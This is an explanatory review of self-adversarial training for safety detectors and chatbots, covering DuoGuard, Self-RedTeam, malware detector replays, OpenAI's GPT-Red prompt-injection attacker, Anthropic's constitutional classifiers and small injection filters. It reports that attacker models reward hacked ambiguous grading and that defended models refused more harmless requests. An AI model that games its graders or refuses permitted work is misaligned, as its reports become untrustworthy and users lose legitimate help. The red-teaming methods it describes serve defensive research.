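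The generator takes a labelled example and writes a similar one in the target language, with instructions to keep it harmful or harmless like the original. If the detector's classification of the new example differs from the inherited label, the example joins the training set. Each round, the team retrains the detector from scratch on the original examples and everything added since. The generator is also trained to produce more of the kinds of text that the detector got wrong.

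Deng's team reports that DuoGuard, with half a billion parameters, scored on average about 10% higher than larger detectors on six benchmarks in four languages, and over 20% higher than others of similar size. The outside signal comes from the labels supplied with the original examples. Training also keeps those examples in every round, which is consistent with the theoretical support for accumulating data.

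The team also proved that an idealised version of the loop converges. As in the $xy$ game, a penalty provides the stability. Here it discourages the generator from departing from its original behaviour $p_{\text{ref}}$. For a label $y$, the generator's best strategy is to write a text $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\left(\frac{1}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the detector gives to the inherited label and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take two texts that the generator was originally equally likely to write, and suppose the detector gives the inherited label a probability of 0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other. With $\beta=1$, the generator now writes the first text nine times as often as the second. With $\beta=2$, it does so only three times as often.

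A stronger penalty makes the loop more stable and keeps the generator's text closer to ordinary language, but makes unusual attacks rarer. The proof assumes that the inherited labels are correct and that both players can choose any probabilities, which real models cannot do.

The assumption that generated texts keep their original labels matters a great deal when only misclassified examples enter training. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 texts and accidentally changes the true label of 50, and the detector identifies the true label 90% of the time. It makes 95 real mistakes on the 950 correctly labelled texts. On the other 50, it identifies the true label 45 times, but those answers count as mistakes because they differ from the inherited label. Of the 140 texts added to the training set, 45 (32%) have wrong labels, compared with 5% of all the generated texts.

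In general, if $q$ is the share of wrong labels among the generated texts and $a$ is the detector's accuracy, the share among the selected texts is

$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)(1-a)}$$

The mislabelled share of the selected texts grows as the detector improves. At 98% accuracy, with the same 5% of wrong labels, it would be 72%. The original examples dilute these errors, and Deng's team also filters the data and has a model judge the generated text. These checks therefore seem to become more important in later rounds, when good benchmark scores might lead an operator to relax them.

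### A chatbot that attacks itself

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The defender is a chatbot that has to refuse harmful requests, not a detector, but deciding what to refuse is a similar task.

The attacker receives one of 26,000 existing requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. It rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. The defender answers, and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every time by refusing everything.

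The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the intent of the original request, which corresponds to the gates in the hallucination experiment. This reward did not always preserve the intent. When the team trained an attacker against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its rewritten requests kept their original intent late in training. This attacker also used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, probably because the defender learned to resist each one that worked.

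The comparison below uses two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. One trained on fixed attacks and the other through self-play, and both also trained on ordinary conversation.

| Training | Attack success rate, WildGuard test | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak test | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 98.8% |
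| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.9% |

Self-play gave better protection than fixed attacks but led to more refusals of harmless requests. The increase was larger for other models. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, refused 1.6% of harmless requests before self-play and 6.4% after. A version of Llama whose safety training had been removed refused 19.4% after self-play. The practice in ordinary conversation was also necessary. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, while with it the rate was 38.1%.

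Self-play also gives limited protection against attackers who plan over several messages. One automated attack of this kind succeeded 76% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66% of the time after self-play.

Liu and colleagues proved that if the two players reach equilibrium, the defender answers every request safely. "Safely" means that the judge approves the answer, so the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes the judge makes consistently. This is the practical form of Yi and colleagues' proof that the model ends up with the verifier's bias.

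The team offers good evidence that the gains are not specific to WildGuard. Training with a different safety classifier as judge produced even better results on eight of eleven safety measures. Success rates also fell for the attacks that adapted to the defender, which other judges scored. Nearly all results improved on the benchmarks that use fixed labels instead of a judge, although Llama did slightly worse on one. These results would not reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

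Both DuoGuard and Self-RedTeam also start from large existing collections of examples, which probably helps keep their generated text varied. Yu and colleagues had several language models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds the requests contained. Without examples to start from, the most varied set had about 12 kinds. When the prompts drew on a whole existing dataset, the number rose to about 29.

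The same paper shows how unreliable a language model can be as a judge. The team selected 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could make the worse response look better, and had various models choose the better response. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly in only 36% of cases, which is worse than random guessing. Giving it a list of explicit criteria raised this to 75%, and the best model reached 84% with such a list. The cases were chosen to be difficult, but a generator rewarded for misleading a judge will also tend to produce difficult cases.

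## Malware detectors replayed on years of real samples

Security researchers keep dated collections of malware (malicious software), so they can test a self-updating detector on files in the order they appeared. They train it on the oldest files, then feed it newer ones and let it update itself. They know the correct labels of the newer files but use them only to score the detector. The detectors in these tests label incoming files and don't generate attacks, so the results provide little evidence about detectors that do.

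### How a replay works

In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) replayed EMBER, a collection of about 1.5 million Windows programs released in 2017 and 2018. Their detector trained on the first month's files and then classified the second month's. The team scored those answers before the detector could add some of the files to its training data and move on to the third month. Every score therefore comes from files the detector had not yet trained on, as in real use.

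A replay tests a detector on malware that criminals wrote, whereas in the laboratory experiments described so far, researchers chose the attacks or built the program that generated them. A replay also includes the changes in ordinary software over the same period, and it can cover enough time to show a slow decline in the detector's performance. One replay below covers five and a half years of Android apps.

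A realistic replay also needs the right proportion of malware. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If half the files are malicious, about 1% of its "malware" labels are wrong, but that rises to about 21% if only 4% of the files are malicious, close to the share in one of the Android tests below. A test with too much malware would therefore make a detector that retrains on its own labels look much safer than it is.

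Even a careful replay leaves out attackers who respond to the detector, because the people who wrote the archived malware were trying to get past the scanners of their day. The reference labels, which come from security tools and analysts, also contain errors, so a detector that classifies a mislabeled file correctly is scored as wrong. Minnei and colleagues left out the unlabeled EMBER files, which may include some of the hardest cases.

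### DroidEvolver and self-poisoning

In 2019, Ke Xu and colleagues presented DroidEvolver, a detector of malicious Android apps that was meant to need no human labels after its initial training. It combined the scores of five simple models into one verdict on each new app and used that verdict as the app's label. When a model no longer agreed with the group, the system considered it "ageing" and retrained it on the group's labels.

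This can go wrong if, for example, a new kind of malware appears and four of the five models classify it as harmless. The combined verdict is then "harmless", so the system treats the one model that recognises the malware as outdated and retrains it to agree with the others. Retraining removes the disagreement, which was the only sign of trouble.

In 2021, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues retested DroidEvolver in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, after removing biases from the earlier experiments, including an unrealistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps. It did much worse, and its wrong labels eventually caused a sudden, severe drop in performance, which is the self-poisoning described earlier. The team also built an improved version, DroidEvolver++, which held up briefly but then also declined rapidly when it had only its own labels to learn from.

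*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) later compared DroidEvolver++ with several other self-updating detectors, including its own, on five collections of files. The table gives average F1 scores over each test period. All the detectors in the table except DroidEvolver++ use XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

| Files and test period | Never updated | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT, own labels | Retrained on all true labels |
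|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, July 2020 to December 2021 | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, July 2013 to December 2018 | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows programs (BODMAS), April to September 2020 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows programs (EMBER), February to December 2018 | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files, six weeks in 2012 | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

DroidEvolver++ scored lower in all five tests than an XGBoost detector that never updated. Its simpler models explain some of that gap, but a support vector machine, also a fairly simple model, scored 66.3 on the older Android apps without updates, compared with 42.3 for DroidEvolver++. DroidEvolver++ also flagged between 15% and 25% of the harmless Windows and PDF files, while the XGBoost detector flagged less than 4%.

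Adaptive Random Forest, another self-updating method in the comparison, flagged 92% of the harmless files in EMBER as malware. On the PDF files, it flagged almost nothing and missed 80% of the malware.

### Different standards for "malware" and "harmless"

One precaution is to retrain only on labels that the detector is confident about. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter standard to "harmless" labels than to "malware" labels. Malware authors try to make their programs look harmless, so a low-confidence "harmless" label is often wrong. A low-confidence "malware" label is more likely to be right, because detectors flag few harmless apps by mistake. *MORPH* retrains on equal numbers of both, taking the harmless apps with the highest confidence but picking the malicious ones at random from all those above a minimum confidence. The malicious sample can therefore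 include unfamiliar malware that the detector only just recognised. According to the later ADAPT paper, however, *MORPH* flags too many harmless files.

ADAPT also sets a separate confidence threshold for each class, and adjusts both every month. If $\tau$ is the old threshold for a class and $\mu$ is the detector's average confidence in this month's files that it assigns to that class, the new threshold is

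$$\tau_{\text{new}}=\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)\tau$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how fast the threshold moves. For example, with a threshold of 0.70, an average confidence of 0.80 and $\lambda=0.2$, the new threshold is 0.72. On the older Android apps, the best starting thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for "harmless" and 0.63 to 0.70 for "malware". The detector does not train on files that meet neither threshold.

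The thresholds are useful only if high-confidence labels are probably right. To make the detector less overconfident, ADAPT uses mixup, which blends the features and labels of two training files. A blend of 70% of a malicious file and 30% of a harmless one gets a label of 0.7, where 1 means malicious. ADAPT also makes variants of files by replacing some of their features with values from other files of the same class. It discards any variant that the current detector labels differently from the original, and makes no other check.

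Alam and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and ran the detectors on the first six months of the older Android apps. A neural network's F1 score fell from 85.2 to 81.2 when one fixed threshold replaced the adjustable ones, and to 81.5 without mixup. The same changes lowered XGBoost's F1 score by less than half a point.

### How much ADAPT recovered

Self-labelling brought large gains only where the data had changed a lot. With XGBoost on the newer Android apps, ADAPT closed about half the gap between never updating and retraining on all the true labels. On the older apps it closed about a third. A neural network using ADAPT did better on those older apps, with its score rising from 57.0 to 76.8, compared with 89.0 using true labels. There was less room for improvement on the Windows and PDF collections, because detectors that never updated already scored well.

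These averages can hide poor detection. On the newer Android apps, ADAPT with XGBoost still missed 57% of the malware, compared with 66% without updates. On the older ones, it cut the share of missed malware from 43% to 22%, but the false positive rate rose from about 1.0% to 2.3%. With that collection's average mix of malicious and harmless apps, it would catch roughly 150 more malicious apps and wrongly flag roughly 120 more harmless ones in every 10,000 apps.

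ADAPT sometimes made a detector slightly worse. For example, it lowered the score of a random forest (another method based on decision trees) on the BODMAS programs from 96.3 to 96.1. These losses were at most 0.2 points, much smaller than those of DroidEvolver++.

The longest replay shows that results depend heavily on the length of the test. On the older Android apps, XGBoost with ADAPT averaged 83.7 in the first year but 73.2 over the full five and a half years. It labelled a growing share of harmless apps as malware, especially after four years, and the team blames those wrong labels for the rise in false positives. Insomnia, another self-updating method in the comparison, stayed fairly stable for two years and then declined sharply, which a one-year replay would have missed.

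ADAPT also relied on more human labels than the term "self-training" suggests. For most collections, the team chose the thresholds and other settings by trying 200 combinations on labelled files from the months after the initial training period. A detector running alone for years could not repeat that step when the data changed. The method did not depend on perfect tuning, though, since XGBoost still gained 1.2 points on EMBER with the settings chosen for BODMAS.

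### Keeping the original files

The team also tested anchor data directly by running ADAPT without the original labelled files after its initial training, so the detector then learned only from its own labels. On the newer Android apps, dropping those files made little difference in the first year, when the detector still scored 11.3 points higher than one that never updated and 1.8 points lower than ADAPT with the files. On the older apps, the detector at first scored less than one point above the one that never updated. Over the longer test, its average fell to 61.2, below the 66.5 of the detector that never updated.

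This agrees with the theoretical case for keeping original data and suggests the benefit may take years to appear. The two worst-performing methods in the main comparison, DroidEvolver++ and Adaptive Random Forest, also update without reusing their original training data. But they differ from the other methods in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping that data.

### Letting unlabelled files shape the detector

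In ADAPT, the detector learns from labelled files before it labels new ones. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) also uses the new files to train the model that labels them. It turns each program into a small greyscale image and trains a neural network on old labelled images and new unlabelled ones together. The network has to classify the old files correctly using features that do not reveal whether a file is old or new. It therefore relies less on features found only in old malware, which should help it classify new malware.

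The system next discards doubtful labels. It keeps a file only if the network is at least 95% confident and the file resembles others with the same label. The second test removes some of the network's confident mistakes. On average, this filtering raised label accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2% and kept 61% of the files. A second model then trains on the original files and the new ones that passed, using a map of the paths that each program's instructions can take. The first model trains from scratch at each update instead of continuing from the previous month's version, which makes wrong labels less likely to lead to more wrong labels.

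Li and Bertino tested the system on Windows malware from March to December 2024. In each month after the first, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the month before. The labelled files came from March to May. The system made five monthly updates, starting with July's files, and Li and Bertino tested each version on the following month's files.

| Training | Average accuracy |
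|---|---|
| Never updated | 69% to 74% |
| LFreeDA, own labels | 82% |
| Updated with all true labels | 85% to 86% |

The results are ranges because they cover both detectors based on images and detectors based on program structure. About two thirds of the test files were harmless, so a detector that called everything harmless would have been right about 67% of the time.

The claim that LFreeDA matches a method given human labels for 300 new files rests on a figure from an earlier paper, *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*. That method reached a similar accuracy, but over two updates instead of five. Li and Bertino consider the comparison conservative because their test covers a longer period. But the two averages come from different sets of months, so they support a rough match at best. The harmless files were also easier to classify than in real life. They came from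 fresh Windows installations and common applications and had no dates, so they did not change over time as the malware did.

On another collection, where the test held back one cluster of malware at a time as the "new" kind, LFreeDA was right 98% of the time, about the same as the earlier method with 50 human labels. Its accuracy was only 52.9% when it had to identify which of seven malware families a file belonged to. The earlier method did better on that task with ten labelled files per class.

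Li and Bertino attribute this to a shortage of files in some families, and recommend at least 244 unlabelled files per class. That figure is only a rough guide, because just two of the eight classes in the test had that many, and one of those was the class of harmless files. Still, a minimum of this kind would be hard to meet for a new malware family, which usually starts with few known samples.

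### How many human labels make a difference

Minnei and colleagues make the clearest case against relying on self-generated labels alone. They compared these labels with different amounts of human labelling, using EMBER and about 200,000 Android apps. They measured the F1 score of each version of the detector at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives average scores for a random forest.

| How the detector updated | Android apps | Windows programs |
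|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| Own labels, best version | 78.0 | 60.9 |
| Own labels, worst version | 75.0 | 54.6 |
| Human labels for a random 1% of new files | 78.0 | 76.7 |
| Human labels for a selected 1% | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| Human labels for a selected 10% | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| Human labels for all new files | 86.1 | 91.4 |

Self-labelling alone never improved on leaving the detector unchanged. The best version barely lowered the score on the Android apps, but lowered it by more than five points on the Windows programs. The score of another type of model, a support vector machine, fell from 80.0 to as low as 70.7 on the Android apps. In general, the more files the detectors labelled for themselves, the worse they became.

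A small amount of human labelling had a much larger effect. Labelling 1% of the Windows programs, about 600 files a month on average, raised the score by 10 to 12 points. On the Android apps, where 1% is about 140 files per quarter, the result depended on which files were labelled. A random 1% did not help, but choosing the files with a method called BADGE raised the score by two points. BADGE selects files that the detector is unsure about and that differ from one another. Some other selection methods left the detector worse than if it had never updated, because so few files can be a misleading sample.

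Self-generated labels helped once people had labelled 1% of the new Android apps or 2% of the new Windows programs. The team retrained the detector on the human labels first, so that it was partly up to date when it began labelling the rest. The best results came from letting it label only 10% or 20% of the new files. But the team picked those combinations because they scored highest in the test, so the gain is probably larger than an operator could expect. As people labelled more files, the gain from self-labelling disappeared.

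The Android part may also not be a strict replay. The paper dates the training apps from 2017 to 2021 and the test apps from January 2020 to June 2022. If those dates are right, the initial training included some apps newer than the first test apps, which would make the detector look better prepared for change than it was.

Alam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about human labels when they allowed a fixed 50 a month, which covered about 4% of the newer Android apps and 2% of the older ones.

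| Labels available to XGBoost | Newer Android apps | Older Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random files a month | 62.5 | 79.2 |
| The 50 least certain files a month | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| The same, plus ADAPT's own labels | 81.7 | 89.4 |

Choosing the files well added almost 19 points on the newer apps, while ADAPT's own labels added only 0.4. On the older apps, ADAPT's labels added 0.7 points and reduced missed malware from 15.8% to 9.6%, but more than doubled the false positive rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%.

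The scores in this table are hard to compare with the earlier ones. On the newer apps, fifty selected labels a month gave a score of 81.3, whereas retraining on every true label gave 68.3 in the main comparison. That is surprising for the same type of model, and may mean that the two tests used different settings or data. Comparisons within this table are more reliable.

Differences in method may explain why ADAPT's own labels improved XGBoost on all five collections while self-labelling never helped in the tests by Minnei and colleagues. Minnei and colleagues used simpler self-labelling, without mixup or thresholds that adjust to the detector's confidence, and kept every self-generated label in the training set permanently. With tree-based models, ADAPT instead starts each month from the original labelled files and adds only that month's self-labelled ones, so an old mistake can survive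 only if the detector repeats it. Neither paper tests which difference matters most.

### Outsiders who shift the data

In all these replays, the wrong labels arose by accident. An outsider who can influence the incoming data could also cause them deliberately, which is called poisoning. In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues studied gradual poisoning of detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and keep updating.

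A simplified detector might raise an alarm whenever a week's traffic is more than 10% above the previous week's. A sudden doubling would set it off. But if someone increases traffic by 9% a week, it doubles in about eight weeks without an alarm, because each week's increase becomes part of the baseline for the next. The threshold detector in the theory section followed gradual changes in the same way, and its own labels could not be used to distinguish natural changes from deliberate ones.

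Self-updating malware detectors face the same difficulty. Alam and colleagues note that an attacker who plants chosen files among the unlabelled ones could make ADAPT reinforce its own mistakes, so that it keeps missing certain malware or flagging certain harmless files. They did not test this, and they describe defence against targeted poisoning as an open problem. Methods like theirs may tolerate some random label errors, but an attacker can design a planted file to cause the most damaging error. An attacker might also interfere with the component that decides whether the data have changed, which is the subject of *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026).

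An attacker can also exploit retraining without poisoning the training data, by changing methods faster than the detector can learn them. In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) trained several attacking programs to use different methods against a detector of malicious network traffic. Retraining generally restored most of the detector's accuracy after each attack, but the next attacker usually lowered it again. The defending program could ask for human labels as well as use the detector's own, so human review may not be enough to stop attackers who keep changing methods.

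## Reports from systems in use

Systems in use, unlike the detectors in these replays, face attackers who respond to them. But nearly everything published about these systems comes from the companies that run them. A company's report is good evidence of how its system works and where people step in. Admissions of failure are usually credible too, since the company gains little by inventing them. Claims about performance deserve more caution, because the company chooses the tests and which results to publish.

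### How GPT-Red trains

In July 2026, OpenAI described an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. GPT-Red mainly produces prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make an AI system do something its developer or user doesn't want. They may be placed in an email or web page that the system reads. The defender is a general language model, not a separate detector, and it has to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task.

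In each training round described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a program picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a model, the defender, to carry it out. The program gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining simulated private data, and one place to write, usually a single search result, email or file. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds and submits a final version. Programs and other language models then check that the attack stays within the rules. An invalid attack receives no reward. If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task with the attack in place.

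The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it can't score well by refusing to do anything. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as the Self-RedTeam attacker did when it trained against a fixed defender. OpenAI therefore used many defenders that were robust to different attacks, so that the attacker had to look for each one's weaknesses. To test whether it did, the team trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried the attacks that had beaten each model on the other eight. Some failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular models. The test doesn't measure how many kinds of attack there were, and the team based its statement that GPT-Red's attacks are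 diverse on reading examples.

The team also saved versions of both players during one self-play run. Later attackers were generally better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so this run showed little sign of the cycling that can occur in theory. An attacker trained alone did well mainly against the defender used in its training.

A smaller controlled experiment provides the clearest evidence that self-play itself helps. The team trained a small model from the GPT-5 series as the defender against three attackers: a fixed language model, the same kind of model that could also refine its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender became robust fastest, and was most robust at the end, when trained against the self-play attacker.

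GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), it generated attacks for the training of GPT-5.6 only after its own training had finished, so it did not keep learning alongside GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for several earlier models, so the cycle of training an attacker and then training a product against it repeats about once per release.

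### What the results for GPT-5.6 measure

In a direct prompt injection, the user types an instruction into the chat to override the developer's rules. In an indirect one, the instruction is in material the model reads while working. GPT-5.6's failure rate depends heavily on which attacks OpenAI used and who wrote them.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | About 0.05% |
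| Indirect injections, scenarios from a 2025 competition | GPT-Red | 3.77% |
| Indirect injections saved from that competition | People | None |
| Known attacks through connected services such as email | OpenAI's test set | None |
| Known attacks through search results and other tools | OpenAI's test set | 9.0% |
| Attacks and tasks kept out of training | GPT-Red | 11% to almost 50% |

The last row shows the hardest test. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they beat a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out of training one dataset from each kind of task and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs tools to write software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the one where it did best. Some of the failures may be grading errors, since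 the team says noisy labels and unclear cases make a perfect score impossible on some tests.

For the second row, GPT-Red attacked the model afresh, could refine each attack, and succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact figure as 3.77% for Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. The rates for the cheaper Terra and Luna were 3.32% and 2.94%. Their defences aren't necessarily better, because, as OpenAI points out, a model that does less is naturally harder to attack.

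These rates count attempts, which can make the model look safer than it is. An attacker who makes 50 attempts in each of 20 scenarios and succeeds twice in each has a success rate of only 4%, but has beaten the model in every scenario. For the older GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported the share of scenarios in which an attack worked, which was 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people, so those figures can't be compared with the 3.77%.

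The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* also points out that a success rate of about 3.8% lets many attacks through over hundreds of attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 18 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are easier than others. The test also left out protections that surround the model in OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

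A bigger limitation is that GPT-Red or closely related OpenAI attackers wrote most of the test attacks, including those in five of the paper's six benchmarks for direct injections. People wrote the attacks in the sixth as part of a game. GPT-5.6 resisted every saved human attack from the 2025 competition, after the team corrected one grading mistake. But people wrote those attacks for earlier models, and nobody in the test adapted one to GPT-5.6, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would hold up against a skilled person who can keep trying.

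The comparison with older models doesn't isolate GPT-Red's contribution either. On one type of direct injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, but the team chose attacks of that type because they had been hard to resist. GPT-5.6 is also newer and more capable, and differs in many other ways.

The attacks in that benchmark came from an attacker that had specialised in that type, so the gain would probably be smaller on a broader sample of attacks.

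### Ambiguous grading and refusals

In an appendix, Wallace and colleagues describe a form of reward hacking that they say was common among their attackers. Some attackers learned to make ordinary requests that conflicted with an over-literal reading of the defender's rules, so the grading program counted a sensible answer as a successful attack. If such cases enter the defender's training, they teach it to avoid good answers. One of the six benchmarks for direct injections also consists of these cases, so some of the reported progress there may be adaptation to the grading program.

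In an August 2026 note on GPT-5.6, OpenAI (2026) says that its direct-injection tests now use improved grading, which removes ambiguity and is harder to exploit. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it can also lower the measured attack success rate without any change in the model, so figures from before and after may not be comparable.

A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. OpenAI states that it tested GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and that the model's normal abilities did not suffer. Neither the announcement nor the paper, including its appendices, gives figures for this. This omission is serious because refusals of harmless requests rose in the Self-RedTeam experiments.

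OpenAI published figures for an earlier, related experiment, in which it trained the smaller GPT-5 Mini to put trusted instructions ahead of untrusted ones. The model's score on one test of unnecessary refusals improved from 0.79 to 1.00, and its score on another fell from 0.91 to 0.90. However, its win rate against another model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Robustness training may therefore make answers somewhat worse even when it doesn't cause more refusals.

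### The case for a flywheel

OpenAI argues for the method on the grounds that a trained attacker can write attacks quickly and in the numbers needed for training, which people can't. It also argues that each more robust model gives the next attacker a stronger opponent to learn from. OpenAI calls this a "flywheel for safety" and plans to keep using human testers, outside testers and monitoring alongside it.

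Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that GPT-Red is better than a human tester at finding exactly what will work. Wallace and colleagues say that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses, and acknowledge that it has had less practice with images, attacks spread over several messages and requests for harmful content.

The retraining loop could slow down as defenders improve. At a success rate of 0.05%, an attacker succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts, so it has few successes to learn from through reinforcement learning. Training the attacker against weaker defenders as well would provide more rewards, but mostly for beating models that OpenAI has already replaced.

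Evidence from outside the project gives another reason to doubt low failure rates until attackers with no part in the training have tried to beat the model. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested a range of published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and broke most of them, including many whose developers had reported very low attack success rates. Wallace and colleagues cite this work as a reason to train against an attacker that adapts, and Milad Nasr also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper. The 2025 tests did not include GPT-5.6, which came out later.

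OpenAI continues to test its models after release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes continuous automated searches for ways around the model's safeguards, and says that the company reproduces, fixes and retests the weaknesses reported to it. For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used newer internal attackers and retried attacks that had worked in earlier testing. It claims that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Successful retraining on self-generated attacks would produce such improvements, but a new model can improve for many reasons, and these are again the developer's own results.

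### Detectors trained on synthetic examples

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate detectors that screen what people ask its Claude chatbots and what the chatbots answer. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what content to allow and block. Language models use the rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and the detectors train on them. Each example is labeled according to the rule used to write it, so the label is correct only if the language model wrote what the rule describes.

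Anthropic's first report, of January 2025, covered a prototype and a revised version. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break the prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, but the revised version raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic opened the revised version to public testing for a week in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

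The two tests had different participants and rules, so they don't measure the effect of lowering the refusal rate. They do show that results for a strict prototype can't be applied to the more lenient version that users get.

In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer version that refused about 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is stronger evidence than a test with the generator's own attacks, because the testers could adapt their attacks to the detector. However, Anthropic organised the testing and judged the results. People wrote the rules and decided when to release each version, so the synthetic data replaced much of the labelling but not the oversight.

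Pangram, a company that sells a detector of machine-written text, uses synthetic examples mainly to reduce false positives. According to its 2024 technical report, the company trains a first detector and runs it on a large collection of texts known to be written by people, so every text it flags is a mistake. For each mistake, a language model writes a text on the same subject and of similar length. The detector then retrains on both the human text and the machine-written one. Since the two are alike in subject and length, it has to learn other differences between them.

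Both labels are reliable because they record where a text came from, and the human texts serve as anchor data. However, the search can only find mistakes in the kinds of writing the collection contains, so a detector could still wrongly flag an unusual style that the collection lacks. New anchor data may also become harder to find as more people write with the help of chatbots.

### Two small loops and their human checks

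StackOne, which connects AI agents to business software, offers Defender, a small detector of prompt injections. *Closing the Loop* (Dingeto, 2026) describes how the company updates it. Once a week, an AI agent searches research papers, public datasets and code repositories for new attacks. The system collects attacks instead of generating them, so this is not strictly self-adversarial training, but much of the labelling and filtering is automatic.

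The system gives each candidate text to several advanced language models, and another model judges whether it misled them. The current detector also scores the text. If an attack misleads a model and gets past the detector, the system adds it to the training data. It also adds harmless texts that the detector flags, labelled as harmless. In one week of June 2026, the search found 54 new samples, and the detector missed 31 of them. Dingeto warns that such counts do not measure the detector's general performance, and publishes no figures that do.

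People can review the sources and the new training data, but most runs skip both reviews. An operator always decides whether to retrain. The new version must keep its false positive rate on a fixed set of examples. The process ends in a pull request, a proposed software change that developers can inspect before deciding whether the update goes out.

An outsider could plant examples in the public sources. Dingeto replies that the system drops a planted attack if no advanced model falls for it, and that harmless text the detector flags can enter training only as a harmless example. The second safeguard fails if someone publishes an attack labelled as harmless and nothing else catches the wrong label. The detector would then learn to let that attack through. A test of false positives would not reveal this, because the error is a false negative.

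Sentinel is a smaller system that screens text sent to language models. *How I Built a Red/Blue Team Loop That Teaches My AI Firewall* (Cor E), by Sentinel's developer, describes a nightly test. A language model receives the names of Sentinel's existing detection signatures, example phrases used to recognise attacks, and writes ten attacks meant to avoid them. If any get through, the model proposes one new signature to cover them. A program discards the proposal if it is too similar to an existing signature (the limit is 0.75, on a scale where 1 means practically the same). Otherwise the proposal waits for a person to approve it. The loop adds signatures and doesn't retrain a model.

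In the first run, Sentinel had 51 signatures and missed one attack in ten. The proposed signature had a similarity of only 0.192 to its nearest neighbour. This score shows only that the phrase was new, though Cor E takes it as evidence that the loop had found a real gap. A phrase from an ordinary, harmless request could score just as low, and would cause false alarms as a signature. Cor E gives that risk as a reason for human review, since the loop has no information about a particular customer's normal traffic.

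The count of one miss also depends on the definition. Cor E defines an escape as a score below 0.40, but three of the nine attacks it lists as caught scored between 0.275 and 0.336. Sentinel flagged them anyway, apparently because the test used its stricter setting. By the stated threshold, four of the ten attacks escaped.

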